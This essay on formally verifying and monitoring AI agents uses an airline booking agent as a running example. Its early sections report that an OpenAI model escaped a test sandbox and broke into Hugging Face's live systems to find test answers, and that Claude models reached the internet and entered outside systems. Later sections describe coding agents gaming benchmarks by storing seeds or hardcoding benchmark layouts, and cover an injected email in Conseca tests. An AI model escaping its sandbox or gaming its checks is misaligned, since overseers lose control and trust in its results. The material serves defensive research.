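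Isolation has failed like this in tests of AI agents. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox exploited an unknown flaw in the program that fetched software packages and reached the internet. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured environment. The models got into the live systems of three organisations, although they had been told they had no internet access. Krentsel and colleagues, who discuss both cases, recommend blocking all network traffic by default and testing the isolation before the agent starts.

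A verified harness also depends on the software beneath it. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. They suggest running the verified harness inside a sandbox, so that the harness blocks forbidden actions that arrive through the interface and the sandbox limits the damage if something gets around the harness.

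### Tools that break their contracts

Suppose the airline's rule allows at most one successful refund per reservation. The contract for the refund tool guarantees that an error means no money has moved. The agent requests a $200 refund for RES123, and the payment company sends the money, but its reply gets lost. After 30 seconds, the tool reports an error. The agent tries again, and this time the tool reports success.

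The trace contains one error and one success, so the agent has obeyed the rule, but the passenger has received $400. *Soteria* stops a run when a tool's result breaks its contract, but that wouldn't help here, because the contract allows the tool to return an error, even though this error doesn't have the meaning the contract gives it.

Storage devices can cause the same trouble. A proof that a database survives power cuts may assume that data is safe once the device reports that it is saved. If the device reports this while the data is still in temporary memory, a power cut can destroy the data. Contracts can also go out of date, for example if the payment company changes how it handles lost replies after the airline has finished its proof.

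Testing can expose some of these mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This could reveal an error they mention in an AI-written description of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers. The description kept old votes after new ones arrived, while the real code overwrites them. For the refund tool, the test would have to include lost replies, so somebody would have to think of them first. The airline could also compare its traces with its bank statements every night. This would catch the second payment only after the money had gone, but it wouldn't depend on anyone having foreseen the cause.

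### A requirement that nobody wrote down

Four relatives are travelling on one reservation, RES123, and one of them asks the agent to cancel "my trip". The agent looks up the reservation, confirms that none of its flights has flown, and calls `Cancel-Resv`, which cancels the trip for all four. The agent has complied with every formula for cancellations, because the formulas refer to reservations, not to individual passengers. Language models sometimes write vacuous rules, but these formulas do constrain the agent, so a check for vacuity wouldn't flag them.

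At a conference, Ion Stoica, one of Krentsel's co-authors, described a real, much-discussed case in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. Lorica (2026) retells the story in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, published in the technology newsletter Gradient Flow. In that version, the agent had stopped storing data and was calculating the answers that the test expected.

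The story comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), where it is a little different. The paper's system, Jitskit, uses AI agents to write key-value stores, which save a value under a key and return it on request. The researchers measured speed with YCSB, a standard benchmark that computes each test value from the key and a small number called a seed. After about 12 attempts without progress, the agent noticed this pattern and began to store a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the full value, recomputing the value at every request. The database therefore still stored something, but not the values it had received. It passed every check because the returned bytes were correct. A human reviewer, surprised by the speed, found a random-number generator in the code for reading data.

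The database was only tested, and trying to prove it correct might well have exposed the shortcut. One of Liu and colleagues' example specifications requires each read to return the last value written, and its values are 100 bytes long. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ such values but only 2¹²⁸ 16-byte seeds, so a database that keeps only the seed can't return every possible value correctly. Any attempt to prove the rule for all values would therefore fail, but a proof restricted to the benchmark's values would succeed. For this reason, Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure both to the lack of a requirement that the database preserve arbitrary values and to a benchmark that supplied only predictable ones.

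*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. AI agents repeatedly modified the program to make it faster, and the proof had to hold after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust, but it used more memory, which the proof did not cover.

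Agents can take shortcuts in verified software too. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine written by AI agents and presented as fully verified. Its developers report that it ran a standard set of queries 22 to 61 times faster than two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. On one machine, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to run these queries. Just reading the data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds, so ordinary query processing could hardly be more than twice as fast as Umbra.

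Most of the speed gain came from data structures that the agents designed for each query and the engine filled in before the timing started. In a second version without these structures, the agents wrote the benchmark's numbering scheme into the code, for example that customer k is always in row k − 1. The code checks whether the data fits the scheme, so a proof that the answers are correct can still hold. But a company that bought the engine for its speed would probably be disappointed, because its own data won't follow the benchmark's numbering.

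People usually add the missing requirement after something has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues gave an agent building a database a memory budget of 8 GB. The first working version used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the test starting, because nobody had told the agent to leave some memory free. They added a field for spare memory, and the next version left about 15% unused. The airline could similarly require the agent to confirm which passengers want to cancel, but it would probably think of this only after a family had lost its trip.

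### Harm from permitted actions

An agent's actions can each comply with a rule but together defeat its purpose. Suppose the agent may refund up to $500 without a supervisor's approval, and a passenger demands $1,200. The agent sends three refunds of $400. A limit on the total refunded for each reservation would prevent this, and the trace contains everything needed to check compliance with that limit.

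Other combinations are harder to catch. The airline lets passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A ticket reseller asks the agent for 40 seats on a flight in the reseller's own name. The next morning, just before the 24 hours are up, the reseller cancels them and books 40 more, and does the same every morning after that. The flight looks nearly full, so other travellers go elsewhere, and the plane leaves with 40 empty seats. Every cancellation satisfies the flown-flight rule and the 24-hour condition.

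The airline could limit how often one customer may cancel, but the reseller could then use 40 different names. Each conversation would contain one ordinary booking and one ordinary cancellation, so the pattern would appear only in a combined record of the conversations. Even with that record, the airline couldn't easily tell the reseller from 40 people whose plans had changed. A cap on cancellations for each flight would stop the reseller, but it would also deny some real passengers their right to cancel.

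Nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. It would be simpler to forbid the harm itself, here seats staying empty when people wanted them, and use a proof to work out which actions could cause it.

### Specifying harm in the world itself

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something like this for AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

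- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks a proof that the system satisfies the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Tool contracts already form a very small world model, but they describe only what the software does. To rule out empty seats, the model would also have to describe how travellers behave. Nobody can predict that exactly, so the specification might limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding it.

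Overbooking is a simple example. A flight has 100 seats, and the agent decides how many tickets to sell. The specification allows at most a 1% chance that more than 100 ticket-holders turn up. In the world model, each ticket-holder turns up with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If the agent sells n tickets and X people turn up, the probability of harm is:

P(X > 100) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 101 to n

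Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The result is 0.6% for 104 tickets and 1.7% for 105, so the verifier would accept a plan to sell 104 and reject a plan to sell 105.

On a holiday weekend, perhaps 95% of ticket-holders turn up, and the probability of harm with 104 tickets sold is 23%. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about turnout is wrong for this flight. A more cautious model could allow for any rate between 90% and 95%, in which case the verifier would accept only 101 tickets. The guarantee would be more reliable, but the airline would lose most of the extra sales.

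### What Safeguarded AI has done since

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at first. The original plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

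The programme has since cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI systems and moved £18 million from that work into tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

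Much of the work so far is mathematical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham team that studies supermartingale certificates, which prove limits on probabilities. The simplest kind gives every state of a system a risk score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every harmful state, and it must never rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then no greater than the starting score. A starting score of 0.01 therefore proves a 1% limit, however long the system runs. An AI system can search for such a certificate, and a small, trusted program can check it.

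The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 its common language for world models was still a goal. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is software that lets messages through or blocks them, so it is more like the airline's harness than like a model of travellers. The plan still includes work on physical systems, such as balancing supply and demand on a power grid, but the first test will be in an area where people already know how to write specifications.

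### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats any time soon. One reason it gives is that no complete model of that world exists, since physics, chemistry and biology don't supply all the rules a prover would need to derive what will happen. In the overbooking example, the model leaves out storms, illnesses and late connecting flights, any of which can change how many people turn up.

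Dickson also points out that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. If the airline has switched to a plane with 90 seats and the agent's data still shows 100, the calculation will be wrong. No proof covers how people will react, either. Once passengers learn that the airline pays $1,000 to anyone it leaves behind, some who would have stayed at home may come to the airport.

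The usual reply to worries about the model is that it only has to allow for everything that might happen, and it can also allow for things that never do. ARIA's theory teams aim for models of this kind. The safe-distance formula for cars also does this by assuming that the front car may brake as hard as possible at any moment. Such models can make a system more cautious than it needs to be, as with the 101 tickets. Krentsel and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody can use a model to prove that the model itself leaves out nothing important. If we add storms to the overbooking model, it may still be missing something else that matters.

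Another reply is to start with narrow domains. Krentsel and colleagues accept that both gaps can close for an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and keeps the last eight binary digits of the sum. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and everyone agrees on the right answers. But a proof of the adder would cover only its arithmetic. Proving anything about its speed or its behaviour when hot would require a larger specification and a larger model. Chip designers often prove individual circuits correct and then test the whole chip with random inputs. Proofs of parts can also be combined, because one proof can use another's conclusion as an assumption.

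Bad data and wrong assumptions may show up while the system is running. Ammann's plan includes monitors that check whether new observations fit the world model. The airline could compare the share of passengers who turn up at each gate with the assumed 90% and stop overselling if too many turn up. This would limit the damage from a wrong assumption, though it might not prevent the first overfull flight.

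People's reactions are the hardest to deal with. Proofs about a harness handle an unpredictable language model by assuming it might request anything. If the overbooking proof assumed that passengers might do anything, it would have to allow for all of them turning up, so the airline could sell only 100 tickets and would have no use for the proof. To sell more, the airline has to assume something about how people will behave. Its only evidence is how they behaved in the past, and the agent's own decisions may change that behaviour.

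### Which objections apply to interface rules

The airline could instead give its agent the rule "sell at most 104 tickets for this flight". Dickson's objections affect this rule much less than the rule about outcomes:

| Objection | At most 104 tickets sold | At most a 1% chance that more than 100 people turn up |
|---|---|---|
| No complete model of the physical world | Doesn't apply, because the rule concerns only sales | Applies, because weather and illness affect who turns up |
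| Unreliable data | Applies if the count of tickets is wrong, for example because a partner reports its sales late | Applies to the count of tickets and to the estimated share who turn up |
| People's reactions | Don't affect whether the agent obeys the rule, but may make the rule less useful | Apply directly, because the probability depends on them |

Bad data is therefore the only objection that applies fully to interface rules. It was also the problem with the refund tool, whose error message was wrong about where the money was. But an interface rule depends on far fewer facts, and most of them are in software that the airline can inspect and test.

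People can defeat the purpose of an interface rule without breaking it, as the reseller does. Even a harness that enforces the 24-hour condition perfectly lets the reseller empty the plane. In that sense, Dickson's point about people applies to every rule, because people choose a rule for its expected effects, and no proof about the interface covers those effects.

The airline can still use both kinds of rule by choosing a limit of 104 tickets with the probability model and having the harness enforce it. If more people turn up than the model predicted, some passengers won't have seats. But the agent won't have sold a 105th ticket, and the airline can lower the limit for the next flight without proving anything about passengers.

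## How far can a user's wishes be turned into checkable rules?

An airline sets its own ticket limit and can change it at any time. A passenger's wishes are harder to write down, because the agent usually learns them from a sentence or two. Suppose a passenger with two economy reservations writes, "Cancel my trip and get my money back." The passenger booked RES123, the flight out, this morning for $400, paying $250 by card and $150 with a travel voucher. They booked RES124, the flight home, last week for $300, without insurance. Under the airline's policy, only RES123 qualifies for cancellation, because it was booked less than 24 hours ago.

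The agent could do any of the following without breaking a rule:

| What the agent does | A passenger who would object |
|---|---|
| Cancels RES123 and refunds it as the passenger paid, partly in vouchers | One who meant cash, or one who now has a flight home from a city they won't visit |
| Cancels nothing and explains that only RES123 qualifies | One who wanted whatever money was available |
| Upgrades RES124 to business class, then cancels both and refunds everything | One who can't afford the upgrade while waiting for the refund |
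| Asks which of these the passenger wants, and waits | One who reads the question after the 24 hours have run out |

### Unstated, open and unformed wishes

The intent gap in this example has three sources. The passenger may know that the flight home is useless without the flight out but not think to mention it. The passenger may also have used open terms, like "vehicles" in Hart's park example. "My trip" could mean one reservation or two, and "my money" may or may not include a voucher. Finally, the passenger may not have formed a wish yet. Someone who doesn't know that only one flight qualifies has probably never considered whether to keep the other.

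Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect of unstated and ambiguous instructions. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and wrote seven versions of each. One version gave the agent everything it needed. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and obeyed all the constraints in the full version, including any that nobody had told it about. The table shows five of the seven versions:

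| Version | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish without a goal, which a user would notice. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as before but nearly always did something the user would have forbidden. The agents didn't know the rules, and the designers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, so these breaches weren't disobedience. The benchmark detects them by checking a log of the agent's actions, so a monitor could probably have prevented them if someone had written the constraints down.

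### Two passengers, one sentence

Suppose Ana and Ben each have the two reservations above and send the same message. Ana wants to cancel both flights or neither, while Ben wants whatever money he can get today. The airline has banned the upgrade trick, so nobody can cancel RES124. Let w be the message, A the set of traces Ana would accept, and B the set Ben would accept.

1. Any method that computes a rule from the words alone gives Ana and Ben the same rule, R(w), because w is the same.
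2. Ana accepts only traces that leave RES123 in place, and Ben accepts only traces that cancel it. No finished trace is in both A and B.
3. Every finished trace that R(w) allows is therefore one that Ana or Ben would reject.

Suppose two users give an agent the same instruction, w, but want incompatible things. If the rule R(w) is derived only from the instruction, both users get the same rule, and it is wrong for at least one of them. Proving that the agent's trace satisfies R(w) doesn't correct the rule. A better language model doesn't help, because any other rule it derives from w would also be the same for both users.

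The argument applies only where people's wishes conflict. Ana and Ben would both object if the agent sent the refund to a stranger, so the airline can forbid that without knowing which of them is writing.

Further evidence helps if it differs between Ana and Ben. Ben may have accepted partial refunds before, although that shows only what he wanted last time. Ana may have mentioned earlier in the conversation that the meeting she was flying to might still take place. The agent can also ask the passenger. Without such evidence, it must rely on what most people want. If nine in ten passengers who send this message are like Ben, cancelling RES123 is a sensible default, but one in ten will lose a flight they wanted to keep, even if the harness enforces the rule perfectly.

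### From one test to a full specification

Programmers have the same problem with short requests. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to remove duplicates from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2. Another expects [1, 3, 4], because the 2 appeared more than once. A model typically writes code that does the first without asking, and the code looks reasonable to both users.

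Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, proposes that AI should help turn such requests into specifications that a program can check. This goes beyond autoformalisation, because a user's request is usually incomplete and even a faithful translation would leave out part of what they want. The specifications can be partial or complete:

| Kind of specification | What it would contain for the second user | What a program does with it |
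|---|---|---|
| Test | The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should give 1, 3, 4 | Runs the code on that list |
| Code contract | The result contains exactly those numbers that occur once in the input | Checks this each time the code runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition in a language such as Dafny | Tries to prove it for every list |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation designed for one type of software | Generates correct code from it |

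Even simple conditions can be wrong. Lahiri's code for the contract checks that every number in the result occurs once in the input, and that every number occurring once in the input is in the result. A result of 1, 1, 3, 4 can pass both checks, although it contains a duplicate.

Partial specifications can still be useful. Lahiri cites an experiment in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds from large Java projects. Complete specifications have also been produced in some cases. A system called 3DGen has turned written standards for 20 network formats into complete specifications, from which a compiler generates verified code.

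Lahiri's central claim is that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", using the software testing term for a source of right answers. Lahiri had made a similar point in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). A program can check code against a specification, but no algorithm can guarantee that the specification matches what the user meant.

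Automatic tests can still expose some faults. Expert reviewers had given a strong rating to a GPT-4 specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result would always pass. Lahiri's method exposed the mistake by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them. But someone has to supply the correct outputs. If the lists are [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], only the user can decide whether the answer should be [2] or [2, 2].

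*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a request into small requirements and generates tests for each, so that a failed test shows which requirement to repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, the method scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications from text. That score can be calculated only because someone has already decided what each text means. *The Specification Spectrum*, from Imperial College London, argues that writing a complete specification for a messy real application is often harder than writing the program, so formal methods move the work of being precise to the specification without removing it.

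### Contracts have gaps too

People who hire others to act for them also leave things out of their instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts to the goals that designers give an AI system. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every possible situation, but economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people usually can't write one. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the two sides probably didn't mean that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

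Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody can think of everything, or because a court couldn't verify the facts. People leave others deliberately, because thinking through unlikely cases takes time and they may prefer to renegotiate once they know more. A passenger who plans to decide after hearing which flights qualify leaves a similar gap.

Law and custom fill many of the gaps with implied terms. A good human clerk would mention the flight home before cancelling the flight out, even though no rule requires it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on this kind of shared knowledge. A monitor can't easily do so, because it has to decide before the call goes through, using rules that already exist, while a court can supply a missing term after a dispute, when the facts are known.

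### Wishes that form during the conversation

Asking users what they want works only if they know. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. The assistant asks what tone they would like, but they can't answer. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that they want the essay to be restrained but still revealing.

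Research in cognitive science supports this view. People construct preferences over time rather than simply retrieving them from memory, according to *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025). *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) points out that even people with settled preferences seldom remember to mention all of them at the start.

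Kim and colleagues represent a user's wishes after t turns of conversation as a set Iₜ, which can only grow:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

Someone who wants a poem about "an animal" might see a draft about a dog, realise they want it to be about a pet, and later settle on a cat. At each turn, they can express only the wishes they already have in mind. Asking "What type of pet?" may therefore get no useful answer, while showing them a draft about a cat would.

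Kim and colleagues instructed two models to help simulated users discover what they wanted. One mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The other offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The group also trained models to do this. In a study with 75 people, the training improved users' satisfaction and helped them finish sooner.

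Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users sometimes abandon a wish, which their model doesn't allow for. A rule that was right at the start of a conversation can therefore be wrong by the end. They also note that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. If the airline's agent always mentions vouchers first, some passengers may come to want one. The outcome would then match a stated wish that the agent had helped create.

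### What each remedy leaves to judgment

Researchers have tried several ways to narrow the intent gap. Each combines something a program can check with something that a person or a language model has to judge:

| Remedy | What a program can check | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Showing examples | Whether the code gives the answers the user approved | Whether those answers are right, and which interpretations to compare |
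| Letting users approve rules | Whether a plan satisfies the formulas | Whether the formulas match the user's rules and the plan |
| Writing a policy for each task | Whether an action satisfies the policy | Whether the policy suits the request |
| Asking for confirmation | Whether the user approved this exact action | Whether the user understood it |
| Inferring goals | In simple models, whether the agent's choice is the best one given its beliefs | Which goals are possible, how likely they are and how much each outcome matters |

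### Choosing between examples

TiCoder uses examples to find out what a programmer wants. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes several programs for the request, along with several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
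4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then repeats the process.

An even split is useful because either answer eliminates about half of the programs. An airline agent could similarly draft several formal versions of "cancel my trip" and find that they disagree about RES124. It could then ask the user whether to cancel the outbound flight even if the return flight has to stay booked.

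Fifteen programmers tried TiCoder on three tasks. Each task was to find the correct program among five suggestions, if there was one. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they used it and judged tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected result themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than without TiCoder.

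In one test, people had to find the smallest number, starting from 0, that was missing from 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the answer 0 agreed that it was right, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if they had seen it as the suggested answer. When a user answers wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so users need a way to skip questions they aren't sure about.

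In a larger test, a simulated user with access to the correct program answered up to five questions without error, and the accuracy of the chosen program rose by about 46 percentage points on average. The human participants also had a clear description of what the program should do. The results therefore apply best to people who already know what they want. TiCoder can't ask about an interpretation that none of its programs implements.

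### Rules that users approve

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users approve the rules for a plan. In one scenario, a counsellor has to take three relatives to a therapy room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 extracts the rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic, and then back into English for the user to approve. The user also sets how strict each rule is with a slider. A model checker, a program that examines every state the plan can reach, compares GPT-4's plan with the rules and reports any violations. GPT-4 can then revise the plan up to twice.

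Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without these features. They rated the full system higher than GPT-4 alone for usefulness, satisfaction and the quality of its output. When Lee and colleagues removed the step for approving rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules. The study measured what people thought of the plans and did not measure how many were correct.

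The model checker is exact, but GPT-4 writes both the formulas and the formal version of the plan. One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. The rule "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" becomes:

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

By the usual conventions, G applies only to the brackets that follow it, so the formula means that if it is always six o'clock on Wednesday, a dinner party will eventually happen. Since it isn't always Wednesday, the formula is true whether or not there is a party. If G applies to the whole formula instead, a party on Friday would satisfy it, because F allows any later time. A user who approves the English sentence could not notice either problem.

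The sliders weaken the guarantee further, because VeriPlan selects which rules to check partly at random and is less likely to select those with a low setting. Seven participants found the sliders useful for tasks such as scheduling, where they were willing to compromise, but four weren't sure what the percentages did.

### A new policy for each request

An action can be right for one request and wrong for another. Deleting emails is fine if the user wants to clear out junk, but not if they want a summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for every request and ordinary code checks each action against it.

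In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send emails only from Alice, only to colleagues, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it doesn't let the agent delete anything. The check for "urgent" is another imperfect stand-in for what the user means. As written, it is case-sensitive, so it would block a reply with the subject "Urgent: server down".

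Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and emails, and averaged the results of five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, bans only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, bans all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action came from an email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding on every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one planted email and a small set of tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

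The model that writes the policy sees only information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. An attacker therefore can't change the policy by sending an email, but the model also can't predict what a request like "do what my manager's email asks" will involve. Tsai and Bagdasarian add that a policy's quality is limited by how well the model understands the user's preferences. For "cancel my trip and get my money back", Conseca might well forbid an upgrade, since the passenger didn't ask for one. But it would give Ana and Ben the same policy unless something in their trusted records distinguished them.

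### Asking before acting

A harness can guarantee that the agent never cancels a reservation until the passenger has approved that exact action, but approval doesn't show that the passenger understood the consequences. If the agent asks, "Cancel RES123 and refund $400?", the passenger may say yes without remembering that the reservation includes the flight home. Tsai and Bagdasarian also cite research in which people tire of frequent confirmation requests and end up granting too many permissions.

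If the agent decides when to ask, it may not ask at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete instructions for office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models may behave differently, and training can help. An agent trained with the *CLEAT* method (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

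Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. This would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. A request can look complete even when a constraint is missing, whereas a missing goal makes it hard to continue.

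The harness also made a large difference. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. For actions that are hard to undo, an airline would probably do better to have the harness require confirmation than to rely on the agent to ask. The confirmation could also list the passenger's other reservations, so Ana would see the flight home before answering.

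### Inferring the goal

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an agent that doesn't know what its user wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it with a set of situations, the actions available to the user and the agent, and a set of possible goals. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the goal, but only the user knows the goal. The agent assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities each time the user acts.

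Suppose the airline's agent estimates a 70% chance that a passenger is like Ben and a 30% chance that they are like Ana. The airline values getting Ben his refund at 10, cancelling Ana's flight by mistake at −20, and asking a question at −1, because asking takes time.

| Agent's choice | Value if like Ben | Value if like Ana | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel RES123 | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Leave both reservations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
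| Ask, then do what the passenger wants | 9 | −1 | 6 |

Asking is the best choice here. With these values, the agent should ask whenever the probability that the passenger is like Ben is between 10% and 95%. Suppose the passenger adds, "I need the cash for rent," and people like Ben write this three times as often as people like Ana. The probability then rises to 87.5%, so the agent should still ask.

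Proving that this is the best choice given the numbers is easy, but someone has to pick the numbers and the types of passenger to include. The update also assumes that the agent knows how often each type of passenger would write such a sentence.

Researchers have scaled up the approach in games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant watches someone build and joins in, for example by digging out a foundation they have outlined. *MindZero* (2026) explains that an assistant in such tasks gives little help if it infers the goal too late, and may help with the wrong goal if it commits too early.

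Requests in ordinary language are harder to model because nobody can list all the possible goals in advance. Ma and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it can't contain dairy. Their method has a language model propose goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest as the conversation continues. They found it matched users' wishes better than methods that don't track goals explicitly. However, the exact calculation is intractable, and they don't claim their approximation finds the best action.

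### Keeping evidence for rules that no program can check

For some requirements, people may have to accept an agent's judgment, but they can still make that judgment easier to review. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of requiring every relevant form to display a warning prominently. No one is likely to define "prominent" mathematically, but an agent can probably catch many clear failures.

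Matsakis, a software engineer at Amazon, has the agent write an evidence file for each requirement. The file lists what the agent looked at, such as functions and tests, and explains why the agent thinks the software meets the requirement. A small tool called Habeas Codicem checks that the file exists and that the listed material is accurate. If someone later changes one of those functions, the check fails, and the agent has to reconsider its conclusion. Other agents can review the explanation and may notice something the first agent missed.

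An airline could do the same for its rule about compensation. Before issuing a voucher, the agent would have to quote the message in which the passenger asked for compensation and explain why it counts as an explicit request. The harness could check that the passenger sent that message before the agent offered anything. It couldn't check the explanation, but a supervisor could review a sample of the explanations each week. The review might come too late to recover a particular voucher, but it could show the airline where its rule needs a clearer definition.

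### Does a guarantee need an account of intent?

There is a good case that useful proofs don't depend on the agent understanding the user. Moon and Varshney's proofs hold whatever the model requests, even when it has misunderstood the user. If an airline has similar proofs for its harness, an agent that misreads Ana still can't cancel a flight without the required check or send her refund to someone else's card. The airline can establish this before Ana writes anything, and without knowing whether she is more like Ben, because neither of them wants those things to happen.

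The objection is that people use agents to get something done. If Ana loses the flight she wanted to keep, the agent has failed her, even if it broke no rules. In one respect, a safe agent that misreads people may be worse than one that refuses to act, because a passenger who is refused at least knows to try something else. An airline that advertises "provably compliant" bookings could also lead passengers to believe that someone has proved the agent will do what they ask.

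Both arguments are sound, but the first is about harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, and the second is about choices on which people differ. An airline can prove claims about those harms today, but it needs evidence about each passenger to prove claims about those choices.

Rules that don't refer to intent can also limit the harm from misunderstandings. For example, the harness could hold every cancellation for ten minutes, message the passenger a list of the reservations that will remain, and drop the request if the passenger objects. A monitor could enforce the delay without any information about what the passenger wants. The delay would help Ana if she read the message in time, but not if the agent had already emailed her hotel to give up the room. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a similar safeguard, a log that would let users review an agent's actions and undo them where possible.
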